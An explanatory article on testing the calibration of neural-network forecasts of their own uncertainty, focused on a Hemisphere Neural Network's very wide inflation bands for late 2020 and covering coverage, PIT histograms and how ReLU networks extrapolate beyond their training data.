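# Are neural forecasters that warn of their own uncertainty in shocks such as 2020 calibrated, and how can that be tested?

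## What does it mean for a forecaster to report its own uncertainty correctly?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over all possible outcomes rather than a single number. Weather services and the Bank of England were already publishing such forecasts when Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set out how to judge them in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Neural networks, flexible statistical models with many adjustable parameters, can also produce them. Because a probabilistic forecast includes an estimate of its own likely error, it can warn of unusual uncertainty by giving a particular quarter a far wider error band than usual before anyone knows the outcome. One network for US inflation, trained on data to 2019, gave such bands for two quarters of 2020.

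Whether to believe a forecaster's warning about its own uncertainty depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Statisticians have worked on calibration since the 1980s, but mostly as an average over many forecasts, while a warning concerns a few unusual ones.

### Intervals, coverage and sharpness

A forecaster might predict next quarter's annualized inflation rate as a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This is a predictive distribution, which economists also call a density forecast. It gives an interval for any chosen probability. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so the 68% interval runs from 1% to 3%. About 95% lies within 1.96 standard deviations, so the 95% interval runs from 0.04% to 3.96%.

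One miss proves little, since a correct 95% interval misses one time in twenty. Over many forecasts, we can compare the intervals' coverage, which is the share of outcomes that land inside them, with their nominal level, which is the share that should. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain only 80 of 100 outcomes, the forecaster was overconfident. If they contain all 100, they were probably too wide, because that would happen with correct intervals less than 1% of the time.

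A forecaster is calibrated when all its intervals and stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Calibration therefore depends on both forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues define sharpness as the concentration of the predictive distribution, which depends on the forecast alone. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Sharpness matters because someone who always put inflation between −50% and 50% would almost never be wrong, but their forecasts would be useless.

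### The probability integral transform

Checking intervals one level at a time is laborious, so forecasters reduce each forecast and its outcome to one number, the probability integral transform (PIT). It is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. For the inflation forecast above, suppose that the outcome is 4%:

$$\text{PIT} = \Phi\left(\frac{4-2}{1}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.977$$

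Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives the probability of a value at or below its argument. The forecast assigned a 97.7% probability to values at or below 4%, so the outcome was surprisingly high. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, the PIT would have been Φ(0.4), or about 0.66, and the outcome would not have been surprising.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) showed in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that if every one-step-ahead forecast matches the true distribution given the past data, the PITs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the range. The PITs cluster near 0 and 1 when the forecast bands are too narrow, and in the middle when the bands are too wide. Gneiting and Resin (2022) point out in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*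 that uniform PITs also guarantee correct coverage for any interval between two quantiles of a continuous forecast.

### A band that never widens

All of this can come out right for a forecaster with no foresight whatever. Suppose that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point in nine quarters out of ten and 4 points in the tenth, and that an attentive forecaster can recognise the turbulent quarters in advance. One forecaster ignores the signs and always gives a band of 2.9 points either side of the mean. A rival gives 1.96 points in calm quarters and 7.84 in turbulent ones. Over forty years, these are the misses to expect:

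| | 144 calm quarters | 16 turbulent quarters | All 160 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed band | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Changing band | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |

Each forecaster's 95% intervals miss 8 of 160 outcomes, exactly the expected 5%. But in turbulent quarters the fixed band contains only 53% of outcomes, and its forecaster gives no warning of the added uncertainty. The changing band is also sharper, meaning narrower on average, at 5.1 points wide against 5.8.

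The PIT histogram is no better for distinguishing such forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn at random with variance 1 around a mean that changed from period to period. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean. A "climatological" forecaster, named after weather forecasts based only on the long-run climate, issued the same distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' histograms were essentially flat.

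Diebold and colleagues simulated changes in volatility, which matter more for warnings than the changes in the mean in the previous simulation. They generated 8,000 observations from a GARCH process, a standard model of financial returns in which large shocks make further large shocks more likely. From the first 4,000 they estimated one overall distribution, then used it unchanged as the forecast for each of the remaining 4,000. The histogram of the PITs was almost perfectly flat, but their order showed that the forecasts were wrong. Extreme values clustered together, whereas correct forecasts would have scattered them at random.

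A warning therefore needs conditional calibration, which is calibration that also holds within groups of forecasts selected using information known beforehand. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, complained that most of the literature tested only average coverage, even where the size of the errors clearly changed over time. The information must be known beforehand because selecting the quarters with the largest errors after the fact will make even an ideal forecaster look overconfident.

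One natural way to form the groups is by the forecast itself. Gneiting and Resin call a forecast auto-calibrated if, among all the occasions on which the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For warnings this has a plain meaning: collect the quarters with a predicted standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors in those quarters should have a standard deviation of about 4 points. (The check must use errors around the forecast mean. The ideal forecaster in the simulation always states a variance of 1, yet the raw outcomes have a variance of 2, because the mean moves.)

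A test of auto-calibration can reveal false alarms, but a forecaster that never warns of unusual uncertainty can still pass. The climatological forecast, for example, is auto-calibrated because it is the same every quarter, so all quarters fall into one group. To detect missed warnings, one has to group the quarters by outside information, such as stress in financial markets or news of a spreading epidemic.

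### Noise and ignorance

A predicted standard deviation of 5 points can reflect noise in the world, meaning shocks that no available data could reveal. It can also reflect ignorance, since the model may be a poor guide to the quarter ahead if its training data held nothing similar. Machine-learning researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Macroeconomists make much the same division. Ho (2021) explains in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* that a standard model's forecast is uncertain both because nobody knows the future shocks and because nobody knows the model's parameters exactly.

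When noise and ignorance are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ignorance}}^2$$

A total uncertainty of 5 points could thus combine 3 points of noise with 4 of ignorance (9 + 16 = 25), or 4 of noise with 3 of ignorance, or it could be all noise. The quarter's single outcome is evidence only about the total, not about how it divides.

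*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with an example about X-rays. A model gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this forecast may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. Half the patients end up in a cast in both cases, so the forecast is calibrated in both. With only one label per scan, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. A second, independent opinion on each scan can, because doctors disagree about ambiguous scans and agree about clear ones. Forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 can't be tested this way, because that quarter has only one outcome.

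Training cannot solve this problem either. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), no loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that compares predictions with observed outcomes can guarantee that a model accurately reports its uncertainty about its own probabilities. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a stricter check for yes-or-no events. Among cases in which a model spreads its belief over several probabilities in the same way, the event should happen as often as the average of those probabilities implies. This check detects a model whose probabilities are wrong specifically where its stated ignorance is large, but it does not measure that ignorance. In the X-ray case, a model split evenly between 0% and 100% would pass whether or not the scans were ambiguous.

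When someone says a network gave a wide band because it recognized its own ignorance, outcomes can support the width but not that explanation.

### 2020 as a forecasting problem

US gross domestic product (GDP) fell at an annualised rate of 32.9% in the second quarter of 2020, on the first official estimate, as governments and households responded to COVID-19. An annualised rate shows what would happen if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year; the economy shrank by about 9.5% within the quarter itself. The fall was the largest in records that begin in 1947, exceeding an annualised fall of 10% in 1958, as Axios' *Coronavirus pandemic pushes U.S. economy to worst-ever contraction* (2020) reported. The worst quarter of the 2008–09 financial crisis had an annualised fall of 8.5%, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank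 of St. Louis.

Prices moved much less than output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) reports that the index of consumer prices in the national accounts fell at an annualised rate of 1.8%, after rising 1.3% the quarter before. A band scaled to the collapse in output would have been much too wide for inflation. A band of the usual width would also have done badly, because −1.8% lies 3.8 standard deviations below the mean of the illustrative forecast above, with a PIT of about 0.00007.

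Besides being large, the 2020 shock looked like a structural break, which is a lasting or abrupt change in the process that generates the data. Ho lists several reasons. Many layoffs were temporary, so the jump in unemployment faded faster than in earlier recessions. Social distancing made changes in the economy larger and more sudden. Public health began to drive output, which it had not done in recent history, so forecasting models had no variable for it. And people needed forecasts before there were enough new data to re-estimate the models. Good calibration up to 2019, under the old process, therefore does not guarantee good calibration afterwards.

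Ho reproduces forecasts by the economists Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, made as of June 2020 for a given path of unemployment. When their model assumed that shocks were as variable as before the pandemic, the outcomes fell outside the 95% error bands or on their edge. The bands became much wider when they let the variance jump in spring 2020.

It is less clear that "higher volatility" was the right diagnosis. A companion piece, Ho's *How Macroeconomic Forecasters Adjusted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), describes later work by the economist Serena Ng, who added data on COVID-19 cases and hospitalisations to a model. With those data included, the economy's usual shocks were about as volatile as in earlier deep recessions, and variables moved together much as they had before. On that reading, one new kind of shock hit an economy that otherwise behaved fairly normally, and the wider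 bands were a workable substitute for modelling that shock directly.

### Tests in real time and tests run later

In a real-time test, the forecaster fixes each forecast before the outcome, using the data as published at the time. Most evidence about 2020 comes instead from pseudo-out-of-sample tests, in which a researcher later trains a model only on data from before the forecast period and compares its forecasts with what happened. This is reasonable because shocks like 2020 are rare, but it lets in information that no forecaster had at the time.

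Some uncertainty comes from data revisions, because statistical agencies publish early figures from incomplete sources and correct them later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first put the 2020 collapse at 32.9%, then revised it to 31.7% in August and 31.4% in September (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2020). By December 2025 the figure in FRED was 28.0%, or 2.8 times the 1958 record. Revisions can even turn a loss into a gain. The first release for September 2017, a month of two hurricanes, showed a loss of 33,000 US jobs, but later releases showed gains of as much as 38,000, according to The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?*.

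Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, use the term "vintage" for the data as they stood on a given date. They assembled quarterly vintages back to November 1965 because tests on revised data can mislead. In one case they cite, an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it did after revision. Revisions are a smaller problem when inflation is the variable being forecast because, apart from changes of base year, the US consumer price index changes only when statisticians update its seasonal adjustment. The output figures that may go into an inflation model change much more.

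Using old data vintages does not remove the researcher's hindsight. Someone who designs a network after 2020 knows which quarters were hard to forecast, and can try different versions until the uncertainty bands widen in those quarters, even if the training data end in 2019.

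## What did the neural network that doubted its 2020 forecasts do?

The US inflation network with the very wide bands for 2020 began as an attempt to improve the Phillips curve, the relationship in which a busier economy pushes up inflation. To estimate that curve, economists need the inflation rate people expect and the output gap, which is the difference between demand and what the economy can produce without strain. Nobody observes either quantity. In *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, Goulet Coulombe (2022), an economist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, proposed using a neural network to infer both from published statistics. Predicting the size of the network's errors was an extension of that project, and the author called this extension "merely a first step".

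### Separate blocks for separate causes

An ordinary neural network mixes all its inputs from the first layer on, which makes its forecasts hard to explain. Goulet Coulombe's Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN) keeps groups of inputs in separate blocks, called hemispheres, and adds their outputs only at the end, so an economist can read each output as one source of inflation. Most of the inputs come from FRED-QD, a public collection of 248 quarterly US series starting in 1960. The network forecasts consumer price inflation one quarter ahead.

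| Block | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | The date alone |
| Short-run expectations | Surveys of professional forecasters and households, past inflation, other price indexes |
| Real activity | Labour market, industrial production, national accounts |
| Commodities | Oil, gas and metals prices |

Every series enters the network several times, as four lags and as averages over two, four and eight quarters, so one extreme quarter stays among the inputs for about two years. HNN-F, the version that produced the 2020 warning, also multiplies the outputs of the last three blocks by coefficients that depend only on the date, so their influence can change gradually over the decades.

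The network has over two million parameters and fewer than 240 quarters of training data, so it could reproduce the past almost perfectly and still forecast badly. To reduce this risk, Goulet Coulombe fitted each copy of the network to a random 85% of the quarters, used the errors on the other 15% to decide when to stop training, and averaged the results of many copies.

### How the network predicts the size of its errors

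Economists already had GARCH models for this job, as well as stochastic volatility models, in which the variance of the shocks drifts as a random process of its own. One could fit the inflation forecast first and then apply such a model to the errors. With a large network this can fail, because the training errors may shrink almost to zero and leave nothing to model. Goulet Coulombe instead trained both parts together, adding a volatility block whose output *h* is the standard deviation of next quarter's shock:

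$$h_t = \text{trend}(t) \times \exp\big(\text{network}(\text{data}_t)\big)$$

The trend allows for slow changes, such as the calmer decades that followed the early 1980s. It is restricted to be the average of the three drifting coefficients in the inflation forecast, which ties long-run volatility to them. The network inside the exponential has three layers of 100 neurons and takes all the inputs except the date, so it can respond within a quarter. The exponential keeps *h* positive, but it also magnifies changes in the network's output. A rise of 1 multiplies *h* by about 2.7, and a rise of 3 multiplies it by about 20.

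Training minimises the sum

$$\sum_t \left(\frac{e_t^2}{h_t} + h_t\right)$$

where *e* is the forecast error. The first term is large when *h* is too small for the error, while the second makes every widening of the band costly. If *h* were the same in all *T* quarters, the sum would be *S*/*h* + *Th*, where *S* is the sum of the squared errors. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{S}{h^2} + T = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h^2 = \frac{S}{T}$$

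The best constant *h*² is therefore the mean squared error. Suppose four quarters have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points. The mean squared error is 7, so the best constant *h* is about 2.6, which gives a loss of 21.2. If the network can use its inputs to set *h* to 1 in the first three quarters and 5 in the fourth, the loss falls to 16. Training thus favours parameters that raise *h* when the inputs resemble those that came before large errors.

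This loss targets only a standard deviation and does not specify the rest of the distribution. Treating a band of one *h* either side of the forecast as a 68% interval therefore requires assuming that the errors are roughly normal.

The overall level of *h* is also in some doubt. Because *h* is the product of a trend and an exponential part, doubling one and halving the other would leave it unchanged, so Goulet Coulombe normalised both parts' outputs to average 1. This leaves the formula without a free number to match the typical *h* to the typical error, and the paper's account of the volatility block describes no later rescaling. Comparisons of *h* between quarters are therefore easier to trust than its absolute size, on which calibration depends.

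### Two very wide bands, then narrow ones

Goulet Coulombe trained this network on data to the end of 2019, then fed in later data without retraining it. Over the historical period, predicted volatility jumped in recessions that came with large swings in oil prices, and it peaked in the two inflation spirals of the 1970s. Predicted volatility for the third and fourth quarters of 2020 exceeded those peaks "by a huge margin". For the first quarter of 2021 the band was narrow again, and its lower edge, one standard deviation below the forecast, no longer reached down to the 2% inflation target.

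The point forecasts show why this pattern impressed the author. After activity collapsed in spring 2020, the network forecast a sharp drop in inflation for the third quarter, which was badly wrong. Its forecasts for 2021 were close to the actual rise in inflation, while models that measured the output gap from unemployment forecast far too small a rise.

Goulet Coulombe concluded that a forecaster would have discarded the 2020 forecasts beforehand and kept those for 2021. Several facts support this. The training data contained nothing from 2020, so the network could not have learned from the pandemic which quarters to mark as uncertain. The bands were widest for the worst forecasts and narrowed in time for the good ones, whereas a network that had simply broken down might have kept producing enormous bands. A central bank that ignored any forecast with a very wide band would have avoided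 a false alarm about falling prices and kept an early signal of the inflation that followed. The rule would have worked even if the exact widths were wrong, since it only had to separate usable forecasts from unusable ones.

In a milder example from the financial crisis, the paper's forecasts for the first two quarters of 2009 were too low, but the bands widened enough to include the outcomes. However, 2009 lies inside the training period, which weakens this evidence. The paper's historical estimates come from copies of the network that did not train on the quarter being estimated, but those copies did train on other quarters up to 2019, including many after the crisis.

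### The shutdown was already in the data

The network pairs each quarter's data with inflation in the following quarter, so we can work out what information each forecast was based on.

| Quarter forecast | Latest data used | Predicted volatility, according to the paper's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2020Q2 | 2020Q1, with about two weeks of shutdown | Not reported |
| 2020Q3 | 2020Q2, with the collapse in activity | Far above the 1970s peaks |
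| 2020Q4 | 2020Q3, with the rebound | Far above the 1970s peaks |
| 2021Q1 | 2020Q4 | Low; the band excludes 2% |

Goulet Coulombe does not report a very wide band for 2020Q2. The text mentions extraordinary volatility only for the third and fourth quarters, and it places the jump after the first shutdown. The pandemic took forecasters by surprise in 2020Q2, so a very wide band for that quarter would have been the best evidence in the paper. Its absence from the text suggests that the network did not produce one, although it may have widened the band somewhat.

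The forecast for 2020Q3 needed second-quarter data, some of which, including the first estimate of GDP, came out only at the end of July. By then economists already knew that the outlook was unusually uncertain. The warning would still have come before the outcome was known, because the last of the third quarter's price data came out in October.

The wide bands were also a warning about the network more than about inflation. According to the paper, the sharp drop in forecast inflation came entirely from the real activity block, and Goulet Coulombe attributes the wide bands to inputs that had moved far outside their usual range. The bad forecast and the warning therefore seem to have had the same cause. A forecast based on average inflation over the previous ten years would not have shown the drop. This doesn't count against the network's calibration, which concerns errors around its own forecast,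 but the wide bands need not mean that inflation had become equally hard for everyone to forecast.

By definition, *h* is the standard deviation of the shocks, so it measures noise. The design therefore supports a more modest description than Goulet Coulombe's statement that the network "knows its forecasts are highly uncertain". The spread across resampled copies of the network would be a more natural measure of uncertainty in the network's own estimates. The paper leaves that spread out of the bands around the inflation forecast and plots it separately, as a band around *h*.

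*h* also did not stay high for as long as the inputs were unusual. When the network forecast inflation for 2021Q1, its lags and moving averages still contained the collapse of 2020Q2 and the 2020Q3 acceleration in producer prices, the fastest since 1960, yet the band was narrow. By 2019, then, the volatility block had learned to respond to something more specific than unfamiliar data in general.

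### How wide were the bands?

The paper's plot of *h* is cut off at 10 "for visibility", and the text doesn't give the values for the two extreme quarters. If *h* is in annualised percentage points, which the paper uses when discussing its inflation forecasts, a band of one standard deviation either side of the forecast was more than 20 points wide in those quarters, but the paper doesn't show how much wider.

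The size of *h* matters a lot for calibration, even if it makes no difference to the rule of discarding very uncertain forecasts. Suppose the forecast missed by 10 points. If *h* was 12, the miss was 0.8 standard deviations, which is ordinary. If *h* was 300, the miss was only 0.03 standard deviations. A normal distribution produces misses that small less than 3% of the time, which would suggest that the band was much too wide, even for 2020.

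Goulet Coulombe does not test whether the warning was calibrated, for example by checking the coverage of the bands or the probability integral transforms (PITs) of the outcomes. The first draft is dated 31 October 2021, so hindsight could also have influenced design choices such as the exponential, the number of layers and the inputs.

The paper doesn't mention real-time vintages either, so the 2020 inputs were presumably revised figures. Revisions probably didn't cause the warning, because the collapse in activity was enormous in every vintage. They could still have changed the width considerably, because the exponential turns moderate changes in the inner network's output into large changes in *h*.

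### Which quarters to leave out

The warning also helped to justify how Goulet Coulombe scored the forecasts. The paper compares the models' forecasts for 2008 to 2021 with and without 2020, and it reports improvements of 10% to 25% for the HNNs when 2020 is excluded. Goulet Coulombe argues that excluding that year is fair because the network's own volatility forecast would have led a user to do so in advance.

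But the paper documents a warning for only part of what it excludes. The exclusion covers all of 2020, not only the last two quarters. For forecasts of average inflation over the coming year, it also covers the first half of 2021, although the paper shows volatility forecasts only for inflation one quarter ahead. A forecaster who discards one forecast also needs another, so a better test would switch to a simple fallback forecast whenever *h* passed a limit chosen beforehand, and then score every quarter.

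Goulet Coulombe's October 2022 policy brief, *Forecasting and Understanding US Inflation with Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for discarding the forecasts. It argues that careful users would have ignored the predicted drop because the model had no information about a government-ordered shutdown, and it recommends combining the network with expert judgment in highly unusual times. The brief does not mention the volatility warning, so an economist could have followed its advice and thrown out the 2020 forecasts without looking at *h*.

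The brief also covers a miss in the first quarter of 2022, which Goulet Coulombe blames on the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the resulting jump in commodity prices. That quarter would have made a useful second test, but the brief gives no error bands for it.

The abstract of the journal version of the Phillips curve paper (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) omits the earlier claim about predicting volatility. By then a separate paper covered the idea, so the omission need not reflect a loss of confidence.

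### The redesigned network

Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023) turned the volatility block into a general forecasting method in *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks*. Their network has two hemispheres, one for the mean and one for the variance. They applied it to US output growth, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and share prices, and trained it with a different loss:

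$$\sum_t \left(\frac{e_t^2}{v_t} + \log v_t\right)$$

Here *v* is the predicted variance, or *h*² in the earlier notation. Apart from constants, this loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. Minimising it finds the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable if the errors are normal, so this network does produce a full predictive distribution.

If the predicted variance is constant, both losses are lowest when it equals the mean squared error. Under the 2022 loss, stating half the true standard deviation raises the expected loss as much as stating double. Under the normal likelihood, stating half adds 1.61 to the expected loss per quarter and stating double adds only 0.64, so training with it discourages overconfidence more than underconfidence.

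Changing the loss doesn't stop a large network from fitting its training data too closely. The predicted mean may follow past outcomes almost exactly, which drives the predicted variance towards zero. Or the variance block may fit the errors too closely while the mean explains little. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that these two kinds of overfitting can produce vastly different models.

The first remedy is to let the two hemispheres share their first two layers. The mean and variance calculations also share steps in a GARCH model, where the variance depends on past errors and those errors depend on earlier forecasts of the mean. The second remedy is to hold the average variance at a fixed level during training. This level comes from the errors of an ordinary network on quarters outside its training sample. The variance hemisphere then has to learn only when volatility should be above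 or below average.

The authors train 1,000 copies of the network, each on about 80% of the quarters. They draw the quarters in blocks of eight, to keep neighbouring ones together. About 200 copies will not have trained on any given quarter, and these supply a more realistic forecast error for it. A regression then relates the held-out errors to the predicted variances:

$$\log e_t^2 = a + b \log v_t + \text{residual}$$

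The authors use the fitted line to rescale every predicted variance, and also correct for having fitted the line to logarithms. (With normal errors, the variances would be only about 28% of their proper size without that correction.) If *b* is 0.5, for example, a variance of 100 times the usual level shrinks to 10 times. The authors point out that this step mechanically gives good coverage within the training sample, but this is average coverage, which even a band that never widens can achieve. For a quarter like 2020Q3, the rescaling would also have to extend the line far beyond the variances used to estimate it.

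The new design also replaces the exponential with softplus, log(1 + e^*x*), which is almost linear when *x* is large. For an *x* of 10, the exponential gives about 22,000 and softplus about 10. The two designs could therefore produce very different warnings from the same extreme inputs, and data from before 2020 would be little help in choosing between them.

The authors also rebuilt the Phillips curve network this way, feeding the outputs of its four blocks into the variance block. Its 68% intervals for next-quarter inflation contained 64.1% of outcomes from 2007 to 2022. The basic method has changed little since. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) still lists the constraint on volatility, the 1,000 resampled networks and the rescaling as its key features.

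### Proactive and reactive volatility

A reactive volatility model widens its bands after large errors. For example, its variance might equal 1 plus half the square of the last error. If the error just before a shock is close to zero, the standard deviation for the quarter of the shock is only about 1. If the forecast for that quarter then misses by 4 points, the next quarter's variance rises to 9 and its standard deviation to 3. Stochastic volatility models also widen their bands late because they infer current volatility from the size of past errors.

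A proactive model uses other data that tend to change before large errors, such as leading indicators of a recession. HNN can be proactive or reactive, since its inputs include past outcomes and many other series. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe it as forecasting volatility proactively "when it can" and reactively "when it must", and the journal version (2026) keeps that description.

The warning for 2020Q3 was proactive in one respect, because the band widened before the network made its worst inflation forecast. But prices had already fallen in the second quarter, so a reactive model would probably have widened its band for the third quarter too. The 2022 paper doesn't plot a reactive model beside the network, so it is unclear how much the extra data contributed.

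A warning for 2020Q2 would have distinguished the two kinds of model more clearly. The 2022 network was poorly equipped to give one because its inputs included oil and metals prices but no share prices, interest rates or credit spreads, and financial markets were already in turmoil in March 2020.

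## Why does a neural network's stated uncertainty rise on unfamiliar data, and when does it not?

The inflation network gave its very wide bands for late 2020 after many of its inputs had moved far outside the range of the training data. Goulet Coulombe interpreted the bands as a sign that the network, which had only macroeconomic data, treated "everything as possible". But training fits a network only to the quarters in its training data, so the bands may have been wide only because of how the fitted parameters happened to respond to unprecedented inputs.

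### Straight lines beyond the data

Both versions of the network use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and gives zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network of ReLUs therefore computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, the outermost of which extend forever. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that any input, if scaled up far enough, stays within a single piece, where each raw output follows a straight line.

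Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a ReLU network's predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside that range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. Their proof covers only very wide two-layer networks trained on squared errors, but the experiments gave the same result for other depths and widths. Smooth units may not do much to stop predictions from diverging. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, report that a network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, diverged on both sides of its data, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side.

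A variance output needs one more step, because the straight line can go below zero and a variance can't. The 2022 inflation network applied an exponential, while the redesigned one applies softplus. Suppose that the line is at zero for an average input and has a slope of 0.5 or −0.5 per standard deviation of the input:

| Input | Line | After softplus | After exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
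| 10 standard deviations out, slope 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 148 |
| 10 standard deviations out, slope −0.5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Two networks of the same design can respond in opposite ways to a quarter unlike any in their training data, depending on the sign of one learned slope. The network gives a wide uncertainty band if the slope is upward and a very narrow one if it is downward.

Softplus gives the variance, so a rise in its output from 0.69 to 5.0 makes the standard deviation only 2.7 times as large. The exponential in the 2022 network multiplies the standard deviation directly, here by 148.

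In practice, hundreds of series feed into the line. Goulet Coulombe standardised each series and then divided it by the square root of the number of series in its group. In a group of 100, a single series 10 standard deviations from its mean therefore enters the network as 1. If all 100 move that far together and have equal weights, they add up to 100. So the network is much more sensitive to a shock like 2020, which moved many series at once, than to an extreme value in one series.

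The band can be too narrow even when the variance slopes upward. The forecast mean also follows a straight line, and if the slope of that line is wrong, the error grows in proportion to the distance. With softplus, the variance grows in proportion to the distance, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the distance. Suppose the slope of the mean is wrong by 0.5 points per standard deviation of the input, and the variance follows the softplus example. At a distance of 10, the forecast misses by 5 points with a stated standard deviation of 2.2. At a distance of 40, it misses by 20 points with a stated standard deviation of 4.5. The error therefore grows from 2.2 to 4.5 stated standard deviations, even though the band widens.

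### What past recessions could have taught the network

The best argument for treating the 2020 warning as knowledge is that the sign of the slope may not be an accident. In the historical estimates, predicted volatility jumped in recessions with large swings in oil prices. If forecast errors really were larger in those recessions, training would have favoured an upward slope in that direction, and the 2020 warning would have extended a real pattern.

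In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear relationships well if the training data covered all directions, but much worse if some inputs had only ever been positive or one input had never varied. By that standard, the warning for the third quarter of 2020 was more plausibly learned than the one for the fourth. The third-quarter forecast relied on data from a collapse in activity, and there had been milder collapses in earlier recessions. The fourth-quarter forecast relied on data from a record rebound straight after a record collapse, which had much less precedent.

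It is easier to justify widening the band on unfamiliar inputs than to justify a particular width. Suppose past data show that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for average inputs and 3 points for inputs 3 standard deviations from the average. A straight line through those two values reaches 7.7 points at a distance of 10, while an exponential curve reaches 39, and both fit the past data equally well. A network can therefore learn from data that its band should widen, but the band could still be badly calibrated because most of its width can depend on the output function a researcher chose.

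### Telling a learned warning from an accident

Researchers could check where the 2020 warning came from without waiting for another crisis, by experimenting on the network.

One test is to train copies of the network from different random starting values. If the network learned the warning from past recessions, nearly all the copies should widen their bands. Starting values can matter in practice. Herrig (2023), in *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks*, tested neural forecasts of daily stock market risk and concluded that they would need a proper initialisation procedure to perform stably.

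Averaging can hide disagreement among the copies. Goulet Coulombe's forecasts average 50 copies of the network. Suppose that half the copies have the upward slope from the table and half have the downward slope. If volatility is averaged in the same way, the exponential version gives (148 + 0.007)/2, or about 74, which could be mistaken for agreement among the copies that volatility is high. When the copies disagree strongly, the highest values dominate an average of exponentials, so purely accidental slopes could also produce a warning on strange enough inputs. Such a warning might be useful, but it would not reflect anything the network had learned about recessions. We can't tell from the paper's chart of the spread across copies whether this happens, because the chart stops at 10.

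One could flip the signs of the 2020 inputs, turning the collapse into an equally extreme boom. A network that had learned to expect large errors after large moves in either direction would widen its uncertainty band again. If the band instead shrank almost to nothing, that would show that the wide band in 2020 depended on the direction of the shock. One could also feed in the real shock at 10% of its size, then 20%, and so on. The smaller versions resemble past recessions, so one can compare the volatility the network predicts for them with the forecast errors in those recessions.

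One could also reset one group of 2020 inputs at a time to its usual level and see when the warning disappears. If resetting oil prices removes it, that fits the historical pattern. If the warning comes from a series that had little to do with past inflation errors, it was probably an accident. Goulet Coulombe ran a related test on other parts of the network, shuffling each variable's history to see how much the estimates changed. For the output gap, for example, average weekly hours in manufacturing mattered most. The paper reports no such test for volatility, and shuffling past values would only show which variables matter within their usual range.

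Goulet Coulombe re-estimated the output gap with training data ending at several dates, the earliest in 2000. Repeating this for volatility, with training data ending in 2007, would show whether the network's uncertainty bands widened for the financial crisis even though it wasn't trained on it.

### Hard cases written off as noise

A network's variance output can be wrong even within the training range. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted a mean and a variance to artificial data in which the noise grew with the input. Within the training range, the fitted mean was almost perfect, but the variance was much too small. The variance also did not rise outside that range, where the mean became badly wrong. One reason is that estimating a variance takes more data than estimating a mean. You can roughly estimate the local mean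 from a single observation, but you can't estimate the spread around it unless you already know the mean.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite problem, in which a network overstates its uncertainty by treating a learnable pattern as noise. A network trained with the normal likelihood on a simple wave with very little noise still had not learned the wave after 10 million updates, although one trained on squared errors had learned it after 100,000. The likelihood divides each point's influence on the predicted mean by its predicted variance. Where the fit is poor at first, the network raises the variance, which reduces the influence of those points and keeps the fit poor. In this experiment the worst-fitted points ended up with about a hundredth of their normal weight.

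Crisis quarters are rare and hard to fit, so they are natural candidates for this treatment. A network might then predict high volatility in recessions because training had stopped improving its fit to them. The warning could still be calibrated, since the errors would be large, but it would reflect how the network was trained more than how predictable recessions are.

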